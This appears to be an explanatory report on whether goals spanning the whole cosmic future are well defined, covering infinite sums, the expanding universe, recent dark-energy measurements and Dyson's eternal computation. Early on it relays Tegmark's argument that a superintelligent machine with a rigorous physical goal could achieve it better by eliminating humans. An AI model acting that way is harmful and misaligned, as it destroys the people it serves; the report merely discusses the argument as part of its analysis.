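# Are Goals over the Entire Cosmic Future Well Defined?

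## What a goal over the whole future must specify

A goal over the entire cosmic future ranks actions by everything that will ever happen, with no cutoff date. Total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, sets such a goal, and so do some objectives proposed for artificial agents. Whether such a ranking exists depends partly on the mathematics of infinite sums and partly on cosmology, because the size and duration of the universe determine how much there is to add up.

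In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2014) argued that a goal for the whole future is hard to define because it has no set endpoint. A chess program has a clear final goal because the game ends and the rules determine which final positions are wins. The goals of a car that must reach an address legally, and of most jobs that people give one another, are similarly clear because the time horizon and context are limited and known. A goal for all future life is limited only by the laws of physics, which physicists do not fully know. Quantum effects aside, Tegmark argued, a truly well-defined goal would state how every particle in the universe should be arranged at the end of time. But time may have no end, and if someone brought about the right arrangement earlier, it would typically not last.

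He also doubted that anyone could say which arrangement to prefer. A function that scored every arrangement would have to cover more than a googolplex of them (10 to the power 10^100). Most contain no stars, planets or people, so human preferences give no guidance on how to rank them.

Some physical quantities do look rigorously definable. Entropy, roughly the disorder of a system, is one, and a closed system evolves towards the most entropy it can have. Without gravity that state is heat death, in which everything is uniform and nothing changes, so Tegmark thought it hardly something to strive for. His other candidates were:

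- the fraction of all matter that takes the form of one organism, such as humans or *E. coli*;
- "causal entropy", a stand-in for how many future opportunities remain open;
- an artificial agent's ability to predict the future;
- the computational capacity of the universe;
- the amount of consciousness in the universe, which one theory equates with integrated information.

Consciousness came closest to standing out, since a universe without any would have no meaning on most reasonable definitions. But he asked whether 10 billion people in unbearable suffering are better than 9 billion happy ones. He concluded that nobody has identified a final goal for the universe that appears both definable and desirable. Humans seem to be a historical accident and not the best solution to any well-defined physics problem, so a superintelligent machine with a rigorous physical goal could better achieve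 it by eliminating them.

Part of this argument is too strict, because a goal doesn't have to score only the final position, as chess does. It can score a whole history, as a person does who wants a good life and not merely a good last day. Such a goal needs no last moment, but it does need a way to add up what happens along the way, which is difficult if time has no end. The same difficulty affects the listed quantities. The human fraction of all matter has a definite value at a given date, but anyone who wants to maximise it over all time must specify a date or a way to average over dates. If the universe contains an infinite amount of matter, the fraction is one infinite amount divided by another.

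### The four parts

The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Forecast for the Next Eon*, wrote a goal over whole histories as a formula. He conjectured that an intelligent community tends, other things equal, to maximise its total number of observer-moments, the short stretches that one gets by chopping up each observer's life. He called the validity of the conjecture highly uncertain and used it as a working hypothesis. The total is

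Θ = ∫ N(t) σ(t) dt, with t running from t_min to t_max,

where N(t) is the number of observers at time t and σ(t) is the average density of their observer-moments. The upper limit may be infinite. That alone does not ruin the goal: if the product N(t)σ(t) starts at c and dies away as c·e^(−t/τ), the total over all time is the finite number cτ, although time never ends. If the product instead stays at a constant level above zero for ever, the total is infinite. A community that always has twice as many observers as another then gets the same score.

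A goal over the whole future has four parts: the region it covers, the value at each location in that region, the aggregation rule that turns those values into a ranking of whole outcomes, and the probabilities. This division is adapted from *Infinite Ethics* (2011), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which divides ethical theories that add up value into four components. The fourth component there is a selection rule, by default "choose an act with the greatest expected value", which uses the probabilities.

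| Part | Winning at chess | Ćirković's total | Total utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region | one game | one civilisation's history | the entire cosmos |
| Value | win, draw or loss at the end | one for each observer-moment | well-being |
| Aggregation rule | none needed | integral over time | sum |
| Probabilities | of the opponent's replies | none in the formula | of every possible outcome |

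The philosophers Christian Tarsney and Hayden Wilkinson define these parts precisely in *Longtermism in an Infinite World* (2023). An outcome is a complete possible world. It contains *value locations*, the things whose value is summed, which may be persons, stages of a person's life, or positions in space and time. A function assigns each location a real number, and the outcome's total value is the sum of these numbers over all the locations that exist in it. That total can be infinite or undefined. Agents cannot be sure what an act will lead to, so they choose between *prospects*, which are probability distributions over outcomes. The ranking must be transitive (if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C), but it may be incomplete, leaving some pairs uncompared.

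Total utilitarians hold an unbounded goal by default. So do many longtermists, who think that the value of present actions depends mainly on their effects on the far future. In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill define the far future as everything from some time onwards, for instance from 100 years after the decision. The scenarios they use to illustrate its size are all finite, ranging from 10^14 future lives, if humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, to 10^45, if digital beings fill the Milky Way. But their definition has no end date, so the limit on future lives comes only from the scenarios.

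Not every concern for the long run is open-ended in this way. Someone can give great weight to the next thousand years and none to what follows. Many ordinary goals, such as finishing a bridge, keeping a promise or seeing one's grandchildren safe, have a boundary from the start. Someone whose preference leads to absurd results when the stakes are infinite can also conclude that the preference was never infinitely strong. Bostrom points out that someone who believes in adding up value impartially cannot do this, because their theory implies that a world with infinitely many good lives is infinitely valuable.

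### Three tests

The French mathematician Jacques Hadamard introduced the idea of a *well-posed* problem in 1902, in a paper on equations of physics. In the now-standard definition, a problem is well posed if a solution exists, is unique, and changes continuously with the data. *Inverse Problems in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2009) credits Richard Courant with first stating this definition in full. Hadamard's reason for requiring continuity concerned measurement. According to *Blindspots of empiricism in the discovery of chaos theory* (2026), he held in his 1923 lectures that a system whose behaviour depended on unobservable differences "would appear to us as being governed by pure chance".

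The same three tests make sense for goals, though applying them to goals over the cosmic future is this report's own framing. A goal is well posed if it ranks the available options, the ranking does not depend on an arbitrary choice of order or cutoff, and tiny changes in the assumed physics do not reverse the ranking.

Existence is the simplest of these requirements, but a formal ranking isn't enough to meet it. A ranking on which every option ties fails because it gives no reason to choose one option over another. Such ties arise when the total value is infinite and no finite act can change it. An incomplete ranking is a less serious problem because it may still cover every choice that anyone will face.

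Under special relativity, a ranking can exist but depend on an arbitrary choice of reference frame. Many proposed rules for comparing infinite worlds depend on when events happen. Observers moving at different constant velocities disagree about how much time separates two events, and no experiment can show which of them is at rest. Wilkinson argues in *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe* that the existing rules of this type therefore rank outcomes differently for different observers. He calls that absurd and constructs a rule that avoids it.

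Stability needs more care. A theory is worryingly unstable when a small change reverses a large difference in value between two options. Reversals between nearly equal options occur in almost any theory and matter little. Suppose one option yields a million units of value now, and another yields one unit a year for as long as the universe can support life. Let ε be a constant yearly chance that everything ends, so that the expected time until the end is 1/ε years. If ε is one in 100,000, the immediate option is ten times better. If ε is one in ten million, the yearly option is ten times better, and if ε is zero, the yearly option is infinitely good. An observer with only a few thousand years of records could hardly tell these cases apart. Strictly, a mathematician would call this problem ill-conditioned while ε is positive and reserve "ill-posed" for the discontinuity at zero, but an agent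 who does not know ε has difficulty either way.

Problems in physics often pass such tests because conservation laws for mass, energy and momentum restrict what can happen. *Toward Well-Posed Problems in the Social Sciences* (2026) applies Hadamard's criteria to social research and argues that no such laws hold for societies, so researchers have to impose stability themselves, for example by registering hypotheses in advance. Conservation laws don't limit what an agent may value either, so if a goal fails a test, the goal itself has to be changed.

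### Why order matters in an infinite sum

The sum of infinitely many numbers, unlike that of finitely many, can depend on the order in which they are added. Suppose an immortal's days alternate between good ones, worth 1, and bad ones, worth −1. The running total goes 1, 0, 1, 0 and never settles, so 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … has no ordinary sum. Grouping the terms with brackets gives different answers depending on where the brackets go: (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + … comes to 0, while 1 + (−1 + 1) + (−1 + 1) + … comes to 1. If we count the same days in a different order, with two good days before each bad one, the running total grows without limit, even though no day is left out.

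A series *converges* when its running total settles on a number. It converges *absolutely* if it would still converge with every minus sign turned into a plus. The series 1 − 1/2 + 1/4 − 1/8 + … does so, and its sum is 2/3 in whatever order one adds the terms. A series that converges only because positive and negative terms cancel converges *conditionally*, and then order matters. The standard example is

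1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − 1/6 + … = ln 2 ≈ 0.693.

Take the same terms in a new order, one positive followed by two negative:

1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/5 − 1/10 − 1/12 + …

Combining each positive term with the negative term right after it gives 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + …, which is half the original series and so sums to about 0.347. Yet the reordered series uses every term of the original exactly once. The nineteenth-century mathematician Bernhard Riemann proved that such a series can be reordered to sum to any number. The positive terms alone add up to infinity, and the negative terms alone to minus infinity. One can therefore add positive terms until the total passes the target, then negative terms until it falls below, and keep alternating, with overshoots that shrink toward zero.

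The days of one life come in a natural order, but lives scattered across space and time have no obvious order, so a total that depends on the order of counting fails the test of arbitrary choices. Tarsney and Wilkinson therefore apply their rules only where a sum gives the same result in every order, whether that result is finite or infinite.

Impartiality requires every location to have the same weight, so we can't make the sum converge by counting later lives for less and less. If infinitely many locations each hold at least some fixed amount of good or bad, the terms don't shrink towards zero, and no ordering makes them converge to a finite total.

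An expected value can be undefined even when every possible outcome is finite. Tarsney and Wilkinson mention the Pasadena game, a puzzle from decision theory in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, the player wins 2^n/n if n is odd and loses 2^n/n if n is even. The chance of stopping at toss n is 1/2^n, so the contributions to the expected value are 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. By Riemann's theorem, these terms can be reordered to give any total, so the game has no expected value that is independent of the order of adding.

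### The expanding universe

Whether the sums are infinite depends on how space expands. Cosmologists describe the expansion with the *scale factor* a(t), which measures how much distances between unbound galaxies have stretched by time t. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021) explains in *The Edges of Our Universe* that a(t) equals 1 today and was close to 0 at the Big Bang, 13.8 billion years ago. The expansion does not pull apart things that gravity or other forces hold together, such as atoms, planets and galaxies. The Milky Way will stay with the other 54 galaxies in its Local Group while everything outside the group recedes.

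Around the turn of the century, observations of exploding stars in distant galaxies showed that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. *Dark energy* is whatever drives this acceleration, and it makes up about 70 per cent of the universe's energy density. If its density never changes, it is a *cosmological constant*, an energy that belongs to empty space itself. Matter thins out as space expands but a cosmological constant does not, so the constant eventually dominates. The expansion then becomes exponential. On Ord's figures, lengths double every 12 billion years and so grow about a thousandfold every 120 billion. The limit of this process is *de Sitter space*, an empty spacetime that expands exponentially for ever. Ord adopts this model as the most widely accepted one but warns that it is not settled.

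The *future light cone* of an event contains every point in space and time that something leaving the event could reach at or below the speed of light. Its *past light cone* contains every point from which something could have reached the event in the same way. A decision can influence only what lies in its future light cone, which is therefore called its *affectable region*. A goal might cover only this region or the entire cosmos. The difference can be large, because under accelerating expansion the affectable region contains a limited number of galaxies, even though it has no end in time.

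## Which cosmic futures remain possible and how much of them can be reached

Accelerating expansion limits how many galaxies a present action can affect, because space keeps expanding while a signal travels towards a distant galaxy. Cosmologists calculate this limit using *comoving distance*, which is ordinary distance divided by the scale factor a(t). If two galaxies separate only because space expands, the comoving distance between them stays constant, and it equals their ordinary distance today because a is now 1.

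### How far a signal can travel

In a short time dt, light covers an ordinary distance of c dt, where c is the speed of light, and so a comoving distance of c dt/a(t). The comoving reach of a signal sent now, at time t₀, is the sum of all these steps:

χ = c ∫ dt/a(t), with t running from t₀ to the end of time.

This is the comoving event horizon, which *Locally Supersymmetric Effective Field Theories of Inflation* (2022) defines by the same integral. If time never ends, the integral's upper limit is infinity, and whether χ is finite depends on how fast a(t) grows.

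Suppose the growth is exponential, so that a(t) = e^(H(t−t₀)) with a constant expansion rate H. Then

χ = c ∫ e^(−H(t−t₀)) dt = c/H.

Each billion years adds less than the one before, and the total approaches a finite limit. Ord's doubling time of 12 billion years gives H = ln 2 / (12 billion years) and c/H = 17.3 billion light years.

Now suppose that a(t) grows as a power of time, a(t) = (t/t₀)^p. By a later time T, light has covered

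χ(T) = ct₀ [1 − (T/t₀)^(1−p)] / (p − 1).

If p is greater than 1, the term (T/t₀)^(1−p) shrinks to zero as T grows, and the reach approaches the finite value ct₀/(p − 1). If p is less than 1, both the term and the reach grow without limit. If p equals 1, the formula doesn't apply, and the integral instead gives ct₀ ln(T/t₀), which also grows without limit, but very slowly.

In a spatially flat universe dominated by matter, gravity slows the expansion, and the scale factor grows as t^p with p = 2/3. By time T, a light signal sent today at t₀ has covered a comoving distance of 3ct₀[(T/t₀)^(1/3) − 1]. This is 3ct₀ when the universe is eight times its present age and 27ct₀ when it is a thousand times its present age. The distance grows without limit, so a signal can eventually reach any galaxy, and there is no event horizon.

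The power p depends on what fills the universe. Cosmologists describe each ingredient by its *equation of state* w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. Ordinary matter has w = 0 and a cosmological constant has w = −1. If w is constant, the ingredient's energy density scales as a^(−3(1+w)). If that ingredient dominates a flat universe and w is above −1, general relativity gives p = 2/(3(1+w)), which is greater than 1 exactly when w is below −1/3. Ord gives the same boundary, stating that only a finite number of galaxies are ever affectable for any w between −1 and −1/3.

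A universe's expansion can accelerate forever without limiting how far one can reach. This can't happen if the scale factor grows as a power law, t^p, because p > 1 is the condition for both acceleration and a finite reach. But if the scale factor grows as t ln t, the expansion accelerates forever, while the integral that determines the reach, that of 1/(t ln t), is ln(ln t), which grows without limit.

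### The affectable region today

With a cosmological constant, a signal sent now could eventually reach galaxies up to 16.5 billion light years away, on Ord's figures. This is slightly less than the 17.3 billion above because the universe still contains a good deal of matter, which makes it expand faster now than it will later. *The Shared Causal Pasts and Futures of Cosmological Events* (2013) had earlier given a similar figure using conformal time, which is the integral of dt/a(t) without the factor c. Of a total of 62.9 billion years of conformal time, 46.2 billion have passed, which leaves 16.7 billion.

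The sphere we can still affect holds about 20 billion galaxies and between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. That is less than 5 per cent of the galaxies in the observable universe, since light has reached us from many galaxies that nothing sent from here can now reach. Some of the galaxies we can affect are more than about 14.4 billion light years away and so are receding faster than light. A signal can still reach them because the space behind it is also expanding, which adds to its distance from us.

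The comoving radius of the reachable region shrinks by about one light year each year. About three galaxies a year pass permanently out of reach, only one part in 5 billion of the reachable volume. Ord calculates that a delay of a million years would lose about 0.02 per cent of the reachable galaxies, a billion years about 20 per cent, and 10 billion years about 80 per cent. After roughly 150 billion years, only the Local Group would be reachable. He concludes that there is little reason to rush, because a year's delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than one part in 5 billion.

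All these numbers are upper bounds because they assume travel at light speed. Spacecraft that maintain a fraction f of light speed get f times as far, so they can reach f³ of the volume, which is a thousandth at a tenth of light speed. An expedition that has to report back can go only half as far as one that doesn't, which puts about 2 billion galaxies within reach even at light speed.

After 150 billion years, whoever lives in the Local Group will still have unlimited time, unless there is vacuum decay, a change in empty space itself that would destroy everything in its path. Whether they could keep doing anything valuable depends on the limits on computation. The finite number of galaxies doesn't by itself make the total value finite.

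### The evidence that dark energy is changing

Ord's figures assume a cosmological constant, and since 2024 several surveys have found signs that dark energy is weakening. Cosmologists usually test for this with the formula

w(a) = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a).

Here w₀ is the value of w today and wₐ measures how it has changed. In the distant past, when a was close to 0, w was close to w₀ + wₐ. A cosmological constant has w₀ = −1 and wₐ = 0.

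The tests combine three kinds of measurement. Type Ia supernovae are exploding stars whose true brightness astronomers can estimate, so their apparent brightness gives their distance. Sound waves in the hot early universe left a preferred spacing between galaxies, known as baryon acoustic oscillations, which astronomers use as a standard ruler. They use the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe, to determine the length of that ruler and the density of matter.

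Lahav and Shah (2026) explain in *ΛCDM in a courtroom* that each of the three kinds of data fits a cosmological constant on its own, but that the three then imply different densities of matter. ΛCDM is the standard model, which combines a cosmological constant (Λ) with cold dark matter. Distances measured from galaxy spacing are about 2 per cent shorter than this model predicts when fitted to the microwave background, while nearby supernovae appear about 2 per cent further away than it predicts. Letting w change over time removes most of the conflict.

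Researchers measure such a conflict in standard deviations (σ). If dark energy were constant, a 3σ discrepancy would arise by chance about once in 370 trials. Physicists usually require 5σ, a chance of about one in 1.7 million, before they claim a discovery.

In 2025 the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a telescope survey in Arizona, released its second set of results, from 14 million galaxies. When combined with only microwave background data, the results differed from a cosmological constant by 3.1σ. Adding supernova data changed the difference to 2.8σ, 3.8σ or 4.2σ, depending on which of three catalogues the analysts used.

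The 4.2σ figure has not held up. It relied on the supernova catalogue of the Dark Energy Survey, a separate project that mapped about a tenth of the sky from Chile. *Supernovae Unite* (Camilleri, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes two mistakes that a reanalysis found in the catalogue. One was an approximate formula for dust that was accurate only for dust close to one type. The other was a calibration weight rounded to 0.3 instead of 0.333, which made part of the uncertainty about 20 per cent too small. With these corrections and a better calibration, the significance fell to 3.2σ. The supernova results alone moved by less than 0.2σ, so a small shift in one data set can have a much larger effect on the combined result. Work on the other two catalogues lowered one figure from 3.8σ to 3.4σ and raised the other from 2.8σ to 3.2σ, so the three now agree more closely.

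The Dark Energy Survey then combined all its own measurements from six years, including the slight distortion of galaxy images by the gravity of matter in front of them. In *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes*, Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026) report a difference from a cosmological constant of 2.2σ using this survey alone, 2.3σ with DESI added and 3.0σ with the microwave background added too. When they left out one kind of data at a time, the difference ranged from 2.3σ to 3.2σ, and w₀ was always above −1 and wₐ below zero. Without any supernovae it was 2.6σ, so the signal can't be due to supernova calibration alone.

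Camilleri and colleagues merged two of the supernova catalogues into a sample called Unite, with 2,884 likely supernovae. By itself, the sample is consistent with dark energy that doesn't change over time. Combined with the other data, it is in tension with a cosmological constant at 3.3σ or 3.1σ, depending on which best-fitting point the calculation uses.

| Data | w₀ | wₐ | Difference from a constant | Source |
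|---|---|---|---|---|
| DESI, microwave background, original supernovae | −0.752 ± 0.057 | −0.86 (+0.23, −0.20) | 4.2σ | Lahav and Shah |
| DESI, microwave background, recalibrated supernovae | −0.803 ± 0.054 | −0.72 ± 0.21 | 3.2σ | Lahav and Shah |
| Dark Energy Survey alone | −0.84 ± 0.10 | −0.44 (+0.60, −0.55) | 2.2σ | Abbott and colleagues |
| Dark Energy Survey, DESI, microwave background | −0.82 ± 0.05 | −0.63 (+0.21, −0.18) | 3.0σ | Abbott and colleagues |
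| Unite, galaxy spacing, microwave background | −0.861 (+0.044, −0.042) | −0.60 (+0.17, −0.19) | 3.1σ or 3.3σ | Camilleri and colleagues |

The rows share much of their data, so they are not five independent confirmations.

A Bayesian comparison of the two models gives weaker evidence for changing dark energy. It averages the fit over all the values of w₀ and wₐ allowed in advance, which penalises a model that could have fitted many other results equally well. On this test, the Unite combination only weakly favours change. Lahav and Shah cite odds of 5 to 1 in favour of change for the recalibrated catalogue that gave 3.2σ.

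*Stable cosmology under flexible covariances* (Kolonia, Li and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether the surveys had underestimated their errors. It multiplied the published uncertainties by factors that could increase to fit the data, and allowed the supernova catalogues to share errors. The significance fell only from 3.15σ to 3.07σ. This is good evidence that the error bars are not generally too small. But the method widens errors without shifting measurements, so it doesn't exclude a bias that pushes one set of distances in one direction. Such a bias remains a concern for supernovae. About half of the uncertainty in each modern catalogue is systematic, so more data of the same kind would not reduce it. When Camilleri and colleagues removed the nearest 24 per cent of the Unite supernovae, the best fit moved by about 2σ.

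The main dissent concerns the microwave background. The first stars and galaxies stripped electrons from the gas around them, and these electrons scattered some of the background light on its way to us. The *optical depth* τ measures how opaque this made the universe. If τ is higher than astronomers think, the microwave background implies a lower density of matter, and the conflict between the data sets shrinks. If τ is above about 0.07, a cosmological constant becomes the better explanation, according to work that Lahav and Shah review. Large-scale measurements by the Planck satellite give values from 0.052 to 0.063, with errors of 0.006 or 0.007. Analyses that leave those measurements out give 0.078 ± 0.013. Some astronomers have used the James Webb telescope's observations of early galaxies to argue for a high value, but a more recent compilation of its data supports the large-scale Planck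 values. A high τ would therefore require an error in the most precise measurements, which is possible because the signal is faint.

Other arguments for and against a changing w don't depend on counting σ. Fits that assume a constant w give about −0.97, very close to the cosmological constant's −1. If w changes, that near-match must be a coincidence. The best fits with a changing w also require it to have been below −1 in the past, which the simplest models of a changing field don't allow. An argument for a changing w comes from neutrino masses. Laboratory experiments show that the masses of the three types of neutrino add up to at least 0.058 electronvolts, but with a cosmological constant, the latest cosmological data put the sum below 0.048. If dark energy changes, that limit rises to 0.129, which is consistent with the experiments.

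Specialists interpret this evidence differently. In Schilling (2026), *Dark energy could be fading*, the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans says she is "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected. Lahav and Shah, who belong to both the DESI and Dark Energy Survey teams, call the case "Not Proven", after the old Scottish verdict. Their description fits the data so far better, given how much one recalibration changed the result.

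### The futures left open

Different assumptions about dark energy lead to different combinations of finite and infinite time and reach.

| Future | Scale factor at late times | Time left | Comoving reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmological constant | grows exponentially | infinite | 16.5 billion light years |
| Dark energy weakens, but w settles between −1 and −1/3 | grows as t^p with p > 1 | infinite | finite |
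| Dark energy fades away | grows as t^(2/3) | infinite | infinite |
| Recollapse | peaks, then shrinks to zero | finite | finite |
| Big rip | becomes infinite at a finite date | finite | finite |

The recent fits, taken at face value, give the fading case. Lahav and Shah project a flat universe with w₀ = −0.75 and wₐ = −0.85 into the future. Matter dominates again in about 6 billion years, and the expansion continues forever but more and more slowly. By the calculation for p = 2/3, the affectable region then has no limit in comoving distance. Travellers slower than light would have no limit either if they could maintain their speed, since any fixed fraction of an infinite distance is infinite. Whether they would find infinitely many galaxies depends on whether space as a whole is infinite or just very large.

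If space is slightly curved like a saddle (an open universe), curvature eventually outweighs matter and a(t) grows in proportion to t. This is the borderline case p = 1, in which the reach is still infinite. Assuming a cosmological constant, Camilleri and colleagues find a mild preference for an open universe, at 2.6σ, but their Bayesian comparison weakly favours flat space.

Fading dark energy is not enough by itself to make the universe recollapse. In general relativity, the square of the expansion rate is proportional to the total energy density, minus a term for curvature. In a flat universe, expansion can stop only if the total density falls to zero, which requires something with negative density to offset the positive density of matter. In a closed universe, which curves back on itself like the surface of a sphere, curvature can stop the expansion instead. As the scale factor *a* grows,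 the curvature term falls as 1/a² while matter thins out as 1/a³, so curvature eventually stops the expansion unless dark energy thins out more slowly than 1/a². Lahav and Shah mention both possibilities and find no preference for either in the data. Schilling also describes a final collapse, or *big crunch*, as a remote possibility.

*The Lifespan of our Universe* (2025), by Hoang Nhan Luu, Yu-Cheng Qiu and Henry Tye, calculates from one model that the universe will end in a crunch about 33 billion years after the Big Bang, roughly 19 billion years from now. In this model, dark energy consists of a cosmological constant and the energy of an axion field, a hypothetical field whose particles are extremely light. At first the expansion of space holds the field almost still, so its energy behaves like a constant. Later the field begins to roll towards its lowest energy, and its contribution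 fades. If the cosmological constant is negative, the total energy density eventually reaches zero, expansion stops and the universe collapses.

The figure of 33 billion years depends on each of these assumptions, so it is an example of how soon the universe could end but a poor estimate of when it will. It comes from the model's best-fitting values, and quite different combinations fit almost as well. The fit favours a negative constant but doesn't require one, and a flat universe with a constant of zero or above wouldn't end in a crunch. The calculation also used results from before the supernova corrections. Finally, the model can't reproduce the period with w below −1 that the best fits suggest, because a field of this simple kind never makes the combined w drop below −1 while the total dark energy density is positive.

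In a recollapsing universe, the scale factor a(t) shrinks towards zero near the end, so the comoving distance light covers in each interval dt, c dt/a(t), grows. The total distance is still finite if matter dominates the final collapse, because a(t) then falls as the 2/3 power of the time remaining, and the integral of 1/a(t) converges.

A *big rip* occurs if w stays below −1. The density of dark energy then rises as space expands, and a(t) becomes infinite at a finite date, after the expansion has torn apart galaxies, planets and finally atoms. Because a(t) never drops below 1, a signal's comoving reach is less than c times the time left. The rip comes later the closer w is to −1, and never comes if w is exactly −1. With rounded present-day values and a constant w, it is about 110 billion years away for w = −1.1 and about 1.1 trillion for w = −1.01. The recent fits disfavor this future because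 they put w below −1 in the past but above it now.

### Why past observations cannot settle the matter

These measurements all concern the past. The formula for w(a) is a straight line fitted to the recent history of the universe, and no physical law requires the line to continue. If it did, then with the central values from the fullest Dark Energy Survey combination, w would rise above −1/3 when distances have grown by a factor of about 1.8, above 0 at a factor of 2.3, and above 1 at a factor of 3.9. It would then keep rising forever, making the pressure many times the energy density, which nobody proposes as physics. The reliable information ends roughly at a = 1, but the integral for the reach covers all later times.

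A small leftover constant shows how much the missing information matters. Suppose that dark energy fades almost completely but leaves behind a constant density with a millionth of its present size. No survey could detect so small a part of today's dark energy. Take a flat universe in which matter makes up 30 per cent of the energy density today, and compare three possibilities:

- If the leftover is zero, expansion slows for ever and the reach is infinite.
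- If it is positive, it takes over once matter has thinned out enough, and exponential expansion resumes. Time is endless, but the reach is finite, at more than 500 billion light years.
- If it is negative, the universe collapses after about 35 trillion years, and a signal sent now travels about a trillion light years before the end.

The three universes have practically the same past and would keep looking alike for a very long time. An agent whose goal treats finite and infinite totals differently therefore has the same problem as the agent in the previous section, who could not tell a tiny yearly risk of extinction from none.

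The difference can also affect what an agent should do now. Under a cosmological constant, waiting a billion years before setting out loses a fifth of the reachable galaxies. If dark energy fades to nothing, waiting loses none of them permanently, so an agent who cares only about how many galaxies it eventually settles has no reason to hurry. Current evidence distinguishes the constant from a changing w at about 3σ, but it doesn't distinguish dark energy that fades to zero from dark energy that weakens and then levels off.

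Better data will resolve part of the question. The Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile and a companion survey should together collect about a hundred times as many supernovae as astronomers have observed so far. Lahav and Shah think three years of Rubin observations would probably be enough for a 5σ detection if the central values stay where they are. The LiteBIRD satellite, due for launch in 2032, should measure the optical depth three times as precisely as Planck did. A 5σ result would show that dark energy has changed, but to calculate the size of the affectable region, physicists would also need a theory of what dark energy is, including the value at which it finally settles.

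## Whether computation could continue forever

A civilisation confined to the Local Group would have endless time but only finite matter and energy. In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that a finite supply of energy could support infinitely many thoughts if the thinkers kept slowing down as the universe cooled. He assumed that consciousness depends on the structure of a brain and not on its material. If it depends on flesh and blood, life needs constant warmth and would eventually use up any finite supply of energy.

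### Dyson's argument

Dyson took the rate of thought to be proportional to temperature. Freese and Kinney derive this from quantum mechanics in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*. A system at temperature T takes at least about ħ/kT to change its state, where k is Boltzmann's constant and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. A creature at half the temperature therefore thinks half as fast. Each thought also uses half as much energy, because the energy needed to get rid of a given amount of entropy is proportional to T. Power is the rate of thought times the energy per thought, so it is proportional to T².

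Now let the creature's temperature fall as t^(−α). Over all future time,

thoughts ∝ ∫ t^(−α) dt, and energy ∝ ∫ t^(−2α) dt.

The first integral is infinite if α is at most 1, and the second is finite if α is greater than 1/2. When both conditions hold, an infinite number of thoughts requires only finite energy. With α = 3/4, for example, the number of thoughts grows as t^(1/4) without limit, while the energy still needed after time t shrinks as t^(−1/2).

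But the creature must also get rid of its waste heat, and Dyson calculated that the most a body with N electrons can radiate at temperature T is proportional to NT³. At a tenth of the temperature, the creature produces a hundredth of the heat but can radiate only a thousandth as much, so below some temperature it can't radiate heat as fast as it produces it. Dyson put this limit at (Q/N) × 10^(−12) kelvin, where Q is the number of bits of entropy the creature produces in each moment of consciousness (about 10^23 for one human). For all of humanity, using the electrons in the Earth's biosphere, the limit is about 10^(−21) kelvin. A society that can't cool any further uses energy at a constant rate and eventually runs out.

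Dyson's solution was for the society to hibernate, so that it is awake for only a fraction g of the time but radiates heat all the time. If g and T both fall as t^(−p), heat production, which is proportional to gT², falls as fast as the radiator's limit of T³. The number of thoughts is then proportional to ∫ t^(−2p) dt, which is infinite if p is at most 1/2, and the energy used is proportional to ∫ t^(−3p) dt, which is finite if p is greater than 1/3. In *Dark Energy and Life's Ultimate Future*, Vaas (2006) gives 6 × 10^30 joules as the energy that a society as complex as present-day humanity would need to last forever. The Sun emits that much in a few hours.

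### Objections and the analog reply

*Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (Krauss and Starkman, 1999) concludes that no material civilisation can think for ever in any expanding universe. Krauss and Starkman agree with Dyson that the energy supply is finite, and argue that this holds even without an event horizon. Matter thins out as space expands, and a machine can pull it in from ever greater distances only with a long-range force such as gravity, but expansion limits the region from which gravity can gather matter. In a flat universe dominated by matter, larger and larger structures might keep forming, but sufficiently large, cold ones collapse into black holes. Background radiation thins out even faster than matter, so a finite collector catches only a finite number of photons over all time.

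If dark energy fades away, a civilization could eventually travel any distance, but it still couldn't gather infinite energy in one place. If space is also infinite and matter lasts, it could found infinitely many separate settlements, each with a finite energy supply. If protons decay, it could reach only finitely many galaxies before their matter is gone.

Krauss and Starkman also doubted that hibernation could work. A hibernating society needs an alarm clock, which uses power and, if built from finitely many particles, will eventually fail while nobody is awake to repair it. Radiating heat becomes harder than Dyson's formula implies, because a finite object has discrete energy levels. Once kT is far below the gap between the lowest levels, the object practically stops radiating.

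Their most general objection is that a finite system doesn't have infinitely many of these levels, so it can't perform infinitely many irreversible steps of computation. Each such step gives off heat and so leaves the system at a lower energy level than before.

Dyson (2001), in *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, accepted this for digital life, which stores information in discrete states within a fixed volume, but argued that analog life could escape it. His example, taken from a novel by the astronomer Fred Hoyle, was a living cloud of dust grains that interact through electric and magnetic forces. The cloud expands as it cools. The interaction energy falls as 1/R, where R is the size of the cloud, so the temperature also falls as 1/R and a grain's typical momentum falls as 1/√R. The number of quantum states available to a grain is proportional to the cube of the product of size and momentum,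 so it grows as R^(3/2) without limit, and the cloud never gets stuck in a lowest state.

This answers the argument about energy levels only if the cloud can expand without limit. Under a cosmological constant it can't, because beyond a certain size cosmic expansion overcomes the attraction between the grains. Noyes and Lindesay make the broader point in *Scientific Eschatology* that the region inside an event horizon of fixed size has a finite maximum entropy and can therefore store only a finite amount of information, whether digital, analog or quantum. For the horizon radius they use, 16.6 billion light years, the maximum entropy is about 3 × 10^122 in units of k.

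### What each kind of dark energy allows

A cosmological constant also sets a minimum temperature. Just as black holes emit Hawking radiation, the horizon of de Sitter space fills it with faint radiation at a constant temperature,

T = ħH/(2πk),

where H is the constant expansion rate. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, calculate about 2.7 × 10^(−30) kelvin. The microwave background, now at about 3 kelvin, will cool below this in a little over a trillion years. Dyson's strategy requires a temperature that falls for ever, so it fails here even if the alarm clocks never break.

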